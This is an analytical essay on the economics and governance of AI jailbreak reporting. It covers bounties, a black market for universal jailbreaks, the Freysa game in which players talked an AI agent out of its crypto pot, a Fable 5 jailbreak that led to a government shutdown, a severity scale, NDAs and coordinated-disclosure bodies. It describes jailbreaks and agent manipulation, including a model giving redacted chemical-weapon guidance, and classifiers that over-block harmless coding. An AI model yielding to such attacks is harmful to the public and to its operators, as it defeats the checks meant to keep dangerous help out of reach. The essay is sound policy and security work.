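Buyers would also struggle to check the goods. A broker can try a phone exploit on a phone, but a novice who buys a jailbreak can see only that the model answers, which does not establish that the answers are right. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the answers that passed scored on average about 70 per cent as high for detail as those of a model without safeguards. (Testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, which probably accounts for some of the gap.)

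The buyer of a universal jailbreak would probably need continuing help from the seller, because the jailbreak is more than a text that one person can pass to another. Testers who had got through seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, even with an automated grader to guide them. The Russian broker promised Williams extra payments for this kind of support. Each contact between buyer and seller would give the police another chance to find them both.

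A jailbreak offered for sale may also be available free. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It meant this as reassurance, but at the upper end a patient criminal could get one free on 73 days a year. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Those jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public, so a buyer could hardly expect exclusive use of one.

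Open-weight models are another substitute, since their developers can neither monitor how people use them nor withdraw them. They have also been easy to jailbreak. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports results from an online jailbreaking contest that Gray Swan opened in September 2024. According to the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, contestants often jailbroke Chinese open-weight models within minutes but needed many hours for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who needs only what an open-weight model can do has little reason to pay for a jailbreak of a closed one.

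A jailbreak should sell for more if it unlocks something that no freely available model can do, or if it relies on a weakness that takes months to repair. One that works on several developers' models should also sell for more, because a single fix would not end its usefulness. Strong safeguards raise the price too, because they make universal jailbreaks rarer and so more like the exclusive, long-lasting products that brokers buy. Demand is limited mainly because Anthropic's strictest classifiers block only a few uses, and people with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. Few people want help with biological weapons, but a government with a large budget could be among them.

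### Freysa's prize pot

For most jailbreaks, V is a guess, but it was public in Freysa, a 2024 online game in which an AI agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Players paid to send the agent messages, and anyone who persuaded it to transfer the money could keep the pot. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 per cent more, up to $4,500, with 70 per cent of the fees going into the pot. The pot started at $3,000, and the game's code and the agent's instructions were public, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*.

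One player won $47,316 after 482 attempts by 195 players. By then, a message cost about $449. The first player needed only a 1-in-300 chance of success to break even, while the last needed about 1 in 105. Together, the players paid more in fees than the winner received.

Players also won the next two rounds, for about $12,900 and $20,800. The second round had a maximum fee of $20 because the cost of the first had scared many people away. Oyama and colleagues predicted the same effect for bounty programmes that make reporting expensive.

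Freysa avoided most of the problems that Anthropic and OpenAI have in judging jailbreaks, because an attack succeeded only if it moved the money, and the winner was paid immediately. A company whose AI agent controls real money could count the funds at risk before setting a bounty, as a DeFi protocol can. The game is less useful as a guide to how finders would behave, because its rules allowed players to take the pot. The winner didn't have to launder the money or fear arrest, but someone who talked a company's payment agent into the same transfer would have to worry about both.

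### Contests and publicity

Gray Swan relaunched its contest site, the Arena, on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The new contest covers prompt injections against AI agents. Trend Micro reports that Pwn2Own has also added AI coding tools to its targets, but that contest pays for software flaws, not jailbreaks.

These contests compete with private bounties for testers' time, but the sponsors presumably learn what the testers find. The risk is that contests delay reporting, because a researcher who discovers an attack in September has a reason to save it for a contest in October.

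The Arena's community has about 15,000 people. If a tenth of them entered, the prize money would average $200 per entrant, so most entrants must also want something else, such as practice or a reputation. Gray Swan invites the best performers to join its professional testing work.

Bounties can pay much less per hour than they appear to. Anthropic calculated that its $26,000 reward came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours, but that figure counts only people who succeed. The same reward would have averaged about $28 an hour at the public demonstration's rate of four complete passes in 3,700 hours.

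Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots, but attacking agents takes more technical skill. Contests, bounties and private testing may increasingly rely on the same few people. If so, a developer that raises its reward may mainly draw them away from other tests, as Google may have done in 2024.

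A finder can also publish the jailbreak, which many do on the social network X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. One of the best known, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, posted the Fable 5 examples that Anthropic disputed. Pliny put them on X shortly after the model's release, along with what Pliny said were its internal instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Posting publicly reaches an audience even if the company disputes the jailbreak, which may earn nothing as a bounty report. Some criminals want to show off too. ZeroFox found that a member of a Russian-language forum had shared a complete jailbreak file for Fable 5, with explanations, apparently without asking for money.

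Suppose a tester has a jailbreak that might earn $50,000, but sees only a 30 per cent chance that the company will accept it as universal. Reporting it has an expected value of $15,000, plus any boost to the tester's reputation, which may be small if an NDA keeps the finding secret. A researcher whose public following brings in more than $15,000 of work would do better to publish.

Publishing a jailbreak does less damage than selling it secretly, because the developer sees it when everyone else does and can start on a fix. A DeFi protocol that learned of a serious flaw through publication could lose its funds within minutes. But if a developer needs one to ten days to block a published jailbreak, someone with a list of questions ready has plenty of time to ask them.

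## The Fable 5 report of June 2026 and the scoring of jailbreak severity

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also take it to the government. In June 2026, a finding by researchers at Amazon reached the White House, and about a day later Anthropic shut off its two newest models for everyone. The company and the administration disagreed about how dangerous the finding was, and neither could point to an accepted way to measure the danger. Anthropic has since proposed a measure, which might also help a bounty programme decide how much to pay for a jailbreak.

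### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous help with hacking. Bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak before the launch.

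When Anthropic rejected Pliny the Liberator's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, it said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help, as Kovacs reported. Anthropic judged Amazon's finding by much the same standard a few days later.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to do security work that Anthropic had built the safeguards to block. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought this up on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The contact sounds more deliberate in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which says that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

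Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. in Washington and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to see when Fable 5 would stop responding, lost access at 9.59 p.m.

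The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

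### When Anthropic learned of the finding

Fortune says that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy's call. But on 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic's published timeline doesn't give a date either.

By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had a copy of a report. In its statement that night, it complained that the government had offered only "verbal evidence", but said it had reviewed the findings. The version of the statement that Willison copied refers to "the report". Anthropic later changed this to a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order, so it apparently wasn't sure that it had read the same document as the government. It had also shared a report privately with Katie Moussouris, an outside expert. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would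 never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. That complaint only makes sense if Anthropic knew about the finding before the order.

Amazon most likely told Anthropic on or before 11 June, but the public record doesn't confirm this. If Amazon began testing after the launch, Anthropic had at most about two days before the White House heard. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it needs one to ten days to block an ordinary jailbreak. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw normally gives the company weeks or months to fix it.

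### How dangerous the finding was

The administration was concerned about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic had said that its Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release, so anyone who got past Fable 5's classifiers might gain abilities that no other public model had. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. An earlier Fortune (2026) article reported that officials also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. They described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner".

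Anthropic responded by giving the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company concluded that Amazon's technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

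This comparison is good evidence about the reported flaws, but it doesn't establish what else the technique could have done. Answering the government's concern would require testing the technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test, though the company may have run one.

Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the consultancy Luta Security, gave the most detailed outside reading. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. She did not think this was a bypass. Defenders find, repair and test flaws every day, and she argued that no developer could remove the ability without making its model worse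 at defence.

Her account and Anthropic's are easier to reconcile than they look, because a script that checks a repair by trying to trigger the flaw can also show an attacker how to trigger it. Kahn made a similar point about the finding as a whole, since a model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is evidence of what other models can do, which they knew from their own work, but not of what Amazon found. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, suspected that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had played a part. The company's choice of Moussouris as reviewer may not have helped, since Kahn cites an official who said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

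### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the responses in the remaining cases contain too little detail to help an attacker. The company also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. An attacker who wanted only what was in Amazon's report therefore loses very little. The new classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 outperforms Opus 4.8. The government was worried about that possibility, and Anthropic's comparison did not rule it out.

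Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris called this "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She argued that the organisations that most need help will rarely qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models.

In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists bug bounty work among the activities it expects Fable 5 to block until the company can better identify legitimate users. In the earlier invented race with a bounty of 10, halving only the attackers' search costs would raise their chance of winning from 54 to 68 per cent. That is an extreme case, because white hats can use other models too, and Fable 5's safeguards also hinder attackers. But blocking both groups equally does more harm to white hats, because they obey the rules.

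The episode also raises the problem of which bypasses a bounty should cover. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this zone a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got only into this margin. A programme that paid for every bypass would have to pay for more trivial findings each time it made its classifiers more cautious. To pay only for dangerous results, it would need a way to decide which results are dangerous.

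### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic outlined such a method on 30 June and soon published a fuller draft, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It modelled the method on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it.

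A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
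- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, however, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, whatever its breadth or ease of use.

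Graders can raise the provisional level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a narrow technique revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then finding reasons to reduce it. It offers less protection against a developer that scores the axes too low to begin with, and a zero for capability gain decides the result on its own.

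Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component that many programs use. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, and no other tool could have done so, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that got the same answer from a current model would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

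Amazon's finding would score low by the same reasoning, and perhaps zero if Anthropic's comparison is right. The government could accept the whole scale and still disagree with that score, because a grader has to decide whether to score what the researchers obtained or what more capable users could obtain with the same technique. With a shared scale, both sides could at least have seen where they disagreed.

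A few days before Anthropic's outline, CNAS had proposed a four-part test that government agencies would use to grade jailbreaks. Three of its criteria overlap with Anthropic's: universality, the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks, and how widely it could spread. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation, or an AI agent carrying out a task over many steps. CNAS also wanted the agencies to reproduce each jailbreak and try variants of it on models across the industry, which would have addressed the gap in Anthropic's comparison.

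### Severity levels and funds at risk as a basis for rewards

Anthropic designed the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak. For the most severe ones, it promises to start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not said it will use the scale to set rewards, but a bounty programme needs some measure of harm, and the scale is the closest equivalent to funds at risk in decentralized finance.

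| | Funds at risk | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Money an attacker could take | Added capability, and how soon attackers could use it |
| Result | A sum of money | One of five levels |
| Who works it out | The finder or the protocol | The developer, at present |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Public code and balances | The jailbreak, its output, other models to compare and expert judgement |
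| Why it changes | Deposits rise or fall | Other tools improve, or the technique spreads |

A DeFi protocol can set a reward at 10 per cent of its measure, but the severity scale gives only a ranking. If each level were three times as serious as the last and a CJS-1 jailbreak earned $1,000, a CJS-4 jailbreak would earn $27,000. If each level were five times as serious, it would earn $125,000. Both ratios are consistent with "several times", so a developer would still have to choose the figure that matters most to finders.

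Outsiders can check more than the table may suggest. The criteria are public, and a finder can give the same task to other models and compare the answers, as the signatories of the open letter had in effect been doing. This should make q, the chance of getting paid, easier to estimate than it would be with a secret rubric. But people who haven't seen the jailbreak can't check the result. Anyone could confirm that Wormhole's contract held $736 million. Almost everyone who argued about Fable 5 had to rely on Amazon, Anthropic or Moussouris.

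A developer that used the scale to set bounties would do better to leave out discoverability. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a bounty based on it would pay someone who reports a technique privately less than someone who posts it on X before reporting it. It would also pay least for the jailbreaks that are hardest to find, which are the ones most likely to interest a wealthy buyer.

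Scoring severity by capability gain gives a jailbreak's finder a reason to report at once, because a jailbreak, unlike a flaw in a growing protocol, usually loses value as other tools catch up. But Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available when it assesses the jailbreak, so the finder loses out if a rival releases a stronger model while the report sits in the queue. Immunefi's own programme avoids this problem by counting funds at the time of the report, and a jailbreak programme could likewise measure the gain against the tools available at that time.

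Capability gain also makes each developer's score depend on its competitors. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If graders counted a cheaply jailbroken rival as a tool that attackers already have, weak safeguards at one company would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at the others. FAR.AI's figure is in dollars and an outside group can produce it, but it measures the cost of an attack rather than the harm, so it can't replace funds at risk either.

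Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing software flaws to fix by CVSS score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and what they could reach with it. Similarly, Anthropic's four axes don't distinguish between a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an AI agent that controls a company's servers, which is much more serious. Developers could partly make up for this by searching their records, for models they host themselves, for signs that anyone has used the technique. Outsiders couldn't verify the results, which would add to the credibility problem that Resilient Cyber sees in a scale maintained by the companies being graded.

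On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A common scale would make it harder for one developer to call a jailbreak critical while another dismisses it. However, the system would be used to grade jailbreaks of the Forum members' own models, and the proposal does not oblige any member to adopt it.

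### An open channel without a reward

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported its launch on 1 July. The terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, are much more open than those of the biology bounties. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, but Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

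In the reporting inequality, B is therefore zero, which leaves R, the value of reputation and a clear conscience, as the only reason to report. The right to publish makes R larger than it would be under an NDA. Suppose posting a jailbreak immediately would bring a researcher $10,000 worth of work, and posting it after a fix would bring $8,000 because fewer people would be interested. A researcher who cares even a little about the harm will probably report first. Anthropic could persuade most of the others with about $2,000 each, far less than its biology bounty pays. Someone with a buyer offering $50,000 has no financial reason to use the channel.

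The channel is probably best at attracting people who would otherwise post on X, and may do little to make professionals search more, since they can earn money elsewhere. There seems to be no public count of the reports it has received, accepted or fixed, so it is too early to say whether it works. A count would be especially useful because Anthropic's biology bounty has the opposite terms: it pays testers but bars them from publishing without the company's consent.

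Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. After the shutdown, Anthropic urgently needed to show it had a credible way to receive cyber reports, but it faced no comparable crisis over biology. It also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. If it keeps those promises, the next company to find a serious jailbreak will have less reason to call the White House directly.

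## Confidentiality agreements and the unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed xAI to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers. One, with the details blacked out, showed that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that xAI sent only an automated reply.

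He had written to the safety team address that xAI tells researchers to use for jailbreaks. xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously."

Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak in September while building a research tool, not while hunting for a bounty. Because it worked on models from several companies, he had to approach each of them, and some fixed it. Newer versions of Grok, xAI's model, were later much more resistant, so someone at xAI may have acted on his email, but the company hasn't confirmed this. A finder who hears nothing can't tell whether a company has fixed the flaw or never opened the message, and so doesn't know when it is safe to discuss the flaw publicly.

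Futurism reports that two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, warned the developers of several leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some developers never answered, and others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may stay silent because they fear lawsuits. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from it. This is evidence that developers worry about liability, but not that xAI ignored the email for that reason. An understaffed inbox would explain the silence just as well. Ignoring a report would also be poor protection in court, since the finder keeps a copy and the automated reply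 is evidence that the report arrived.

### Who accepts jailbreak reports

Most developers' bounty programmes cover only conventional security flaws, such as those that let an attacker into other people's accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that Google paid for some attacks on its models, including model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all still excluded jailbreaks.

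| Developer | Where a finder can send a jailbreak | Payment | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Private programme | Yes | NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | No | Timing agreed with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology | Private programme | Yes | NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No | No NDA |
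| Meta | Excluded from its bounty | No | No NDA |

Google says it relies on reporting tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's test of one such method supports them, although the method also made the model refuse more harmless questions. Google's argument would be weak even if every fix took a year, because a company that needs longer to fix a problem has more reason to hear about it early.

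Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of Google's reporting tools. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" sent no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that Google might not act on a report. Both are for flagging a particular answer and leave no room to explain the method that produced it, so a reviewer could remove the answer and the jailbreak would still work.

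Google has a better argument for excluding minor jailbreaks. Its rules (Google, 2023) ruled out harmful answers that anyone could already find online, which is close to the idea of capability gain in Anthropic's later severity scale. This exclusion would spare reviewers many trivial reports, but it would not justify rejecting a universal jailbreak that gives detailed help with chemical weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the private programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That is a little too strong in Anthropic's case, because its May 2026 security bounty rules exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them and ask for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people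 find on social media or other public forums, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). But xAI also had an email address, so the finder still depends on someone reading the report.

Personal contacts help, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has them at many developers. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say that developers dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are, decide for themselves when to fix the problems and don't guarantee that they will act.

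### What the NDAs cover

Anthropic's agreement for its biology bounty bars testers from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications, so a tester whose report OpenAI rejects apparently can't show anyone the rejection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' restrictions as indefinite.

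Neither agreement clearly lets a tester warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Suppose a tester in Anthropic's programme finds a biology jailbreak that also works on Google's Gemini. Anthropic can fix Claude, but anyone else who discovers the technique can still use it on Gemini. If Gemini's answers are as useful as Claude's, the report has done little to protect the public. The tester needs Anthropic's permission to warn Google.

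In its security bounty rules for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic asks finders to wait for written confirmation before publishing, but says that it "will never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to other organisations. It could put the same sentence in its biology agreement.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to want some secrecy. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it immediately, without the equipment or programming skill that many software exploits require. The model's answers may themselves be dangerous, and blocking the jailbreak does not remove weapons instructions that a tester has already published. Private programmes also test safeguards before release, and a company may be unwilling to give outsiders early access if they are free to describe what they saw.

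Fixes can also be partial. When Fable 5 came out, 11 jailbreaks that the security vendor 0DIN already knew about worked on it. A company that believes it has fixed a jailbreak may have blocked only the reported version, and a published description would help attackers look for other versions. This is the best argument for confidentiality agreements that cover resolved jailbreaks. It justifies keeping the exact prompt secret for a long time, but not hiding that someone found a universal jailbreak or how long the company took to fix it.

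The developer grades the reports, and a company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to decide that a jailbreak falls just short of universal. An NDA then prevents the tester from asking an independent expert for a second opinion. The published terms don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI has graded a report unfairly, but the secrecy would make it hard to find out if either had.

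Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Fable 5 report for Anthropic, opposes NDAs in bug bounties generally. She asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially without a guarantee of payment. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the embargo ended after a few months, and in the meantime finders could warn others who were affected.

NDAs may also keep good testers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that were mostly critical of OpenAI's biology bounty. One user with a close interest in the subject wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." A few comments can't show how many skilled people stayed out, and some critics may never have intended to apply.

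An NDA could still cost a company a lot, because every tester gives up the right to publish but only a few earn the reward. In the earlier example, each tester had a one-in-ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If the NDA costs each tester $2,000 in lost publications and reputation, the company has to add $20,000 to the prize to compensate, which is a 40% increase on a $50,000 prize. A narrower agreement might attract the same people without that increase.

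People who find jailbreaks but refuse to sign an NDA can publish them on X instead. A strict NDA can therefore reduce overall secrecy, since the company controls the disclosure of everything its testers find but learns about other jailbreaks when attackers do.

### Narrower agreements and an independent grader

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 proposal would keep NDAs but narrow them. Testers would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers without waiting for either.

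This would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy. A skilled reader might still be able to rebuild the jailbreak from a general description. That risk is greatest for new techniques and smaller for the many jailbreaks that combine methods already in public use.

They also want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for a biologist or security expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies. A finder could then estimate q, the chance of getting paid, before signing anything. But detailed rubrics would also make it easier for testers to write answers that score well without being dangerous, as some did in Anthropic's first private test.

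Ideally, a finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. This is weaker than the binding arbitration available for some bounties on Immunefi, but a company that overruled the experts in half of all appeals would have to explain why.

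Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask developers to run programmes all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI has partly done this by making its biology bounty continuous. The pair also want developers to share jailbreaks and methods of blocking them with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to do this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use it.

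For the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation between finders and developers. It would check who the finder was, accept the jailbreak under a limited NDA and grade it against a common rubric, with specialists to judge the model's answers. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once and set an embargo. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

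Part of this already exists. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past the guardrails of any company's AI models. But that is at most a fiftieth of OpenAI's biology reward and is unlikely to persuade a specialist to spend weeks looking for a universal jailbreak.

The embargo would be the hardest part to design. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all four have fixed it by then is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the clearing house let the finder publish the technique on day 91, it would expose at least one company's users about a third of the time. If it always waited for the last company, a company that never responded could keep the finding secret for ever.

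Under the proposal for published statistics, the clearing house could keep the technique secret but announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak open for 90 days. Attackers would learn which model to try, but not how to jailbreak it. The announcement would also put pressure on a company that had ignored a private report. It is hard to see what else would, since a clearing house can't force companies to join.

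The organisation would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which thieves and intelligence agencies would want. Its funding would come from the developers whose models it graded. If it depended on two or three large companies for most of its income, it might become reluctant to give their models bad marks.

### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave took the idea from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 1988. CERT/CC receives reports of software flaws, finds the companies whose products are affected and arranges an embargo while they work on fixes. It then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding.

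CERT/CC has already done this for jailbreaks at least once, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which warned of two techniques that worked on services from several companies. Someone who found a jailbreak that affected several companies could therefore have reported it to CERT/CC six months before Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI, though many AI researchers would not have known that. In consultations for a new reporting system, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than about the developers' own channels.

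Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so a finder who wanted to warn several organisations had to start again each time. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details developers said they needed, such as the version and whether the finder had used a website or another company's product. Eight of the 12 had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both.

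FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is meant to connect existing reporting systems without replacing them, so that a finder can fill in one form and send the report to several organisations. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows only those that fit the case. It then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download the report or choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which avoids creating a store of unfixed flaws but also means it can't grade reports, enforce an embargo or check whether anyone replied.

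CERT/CC can do some of that. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go from FLARE-AI into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software flaws. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also warn businesses that have built products on the same model. A finder would struggle to identify those businesses. Neither organisation pays, so a finder who wants money still has to go to a private bounty or to 0DIN.

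Developers have helped with the design. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including two each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and Meta, but none from xAI. Advising on a form is a much smaller commitment than acting on the reports it collects. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the launch version as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and does not say whether any of them were developers. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

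### Legal protection for AI researchers

People who look for jailbreaks outside a bounty usually break the developer's usage policy, because they have to ask for things it forbids. The developer could close their accounts or, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that the implied threat of a ban was already discouraging safety research.

Longpre and a larger group of co-authors had proposed two voluntary promises in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first is a legal safe harbour for good-faith research that follows the usual rules of disclosure. The second, which they call a technical safe harbour, protects researchers from losing their accounts, since a promise not to sue is of limited use to someone who can no longer access the model.

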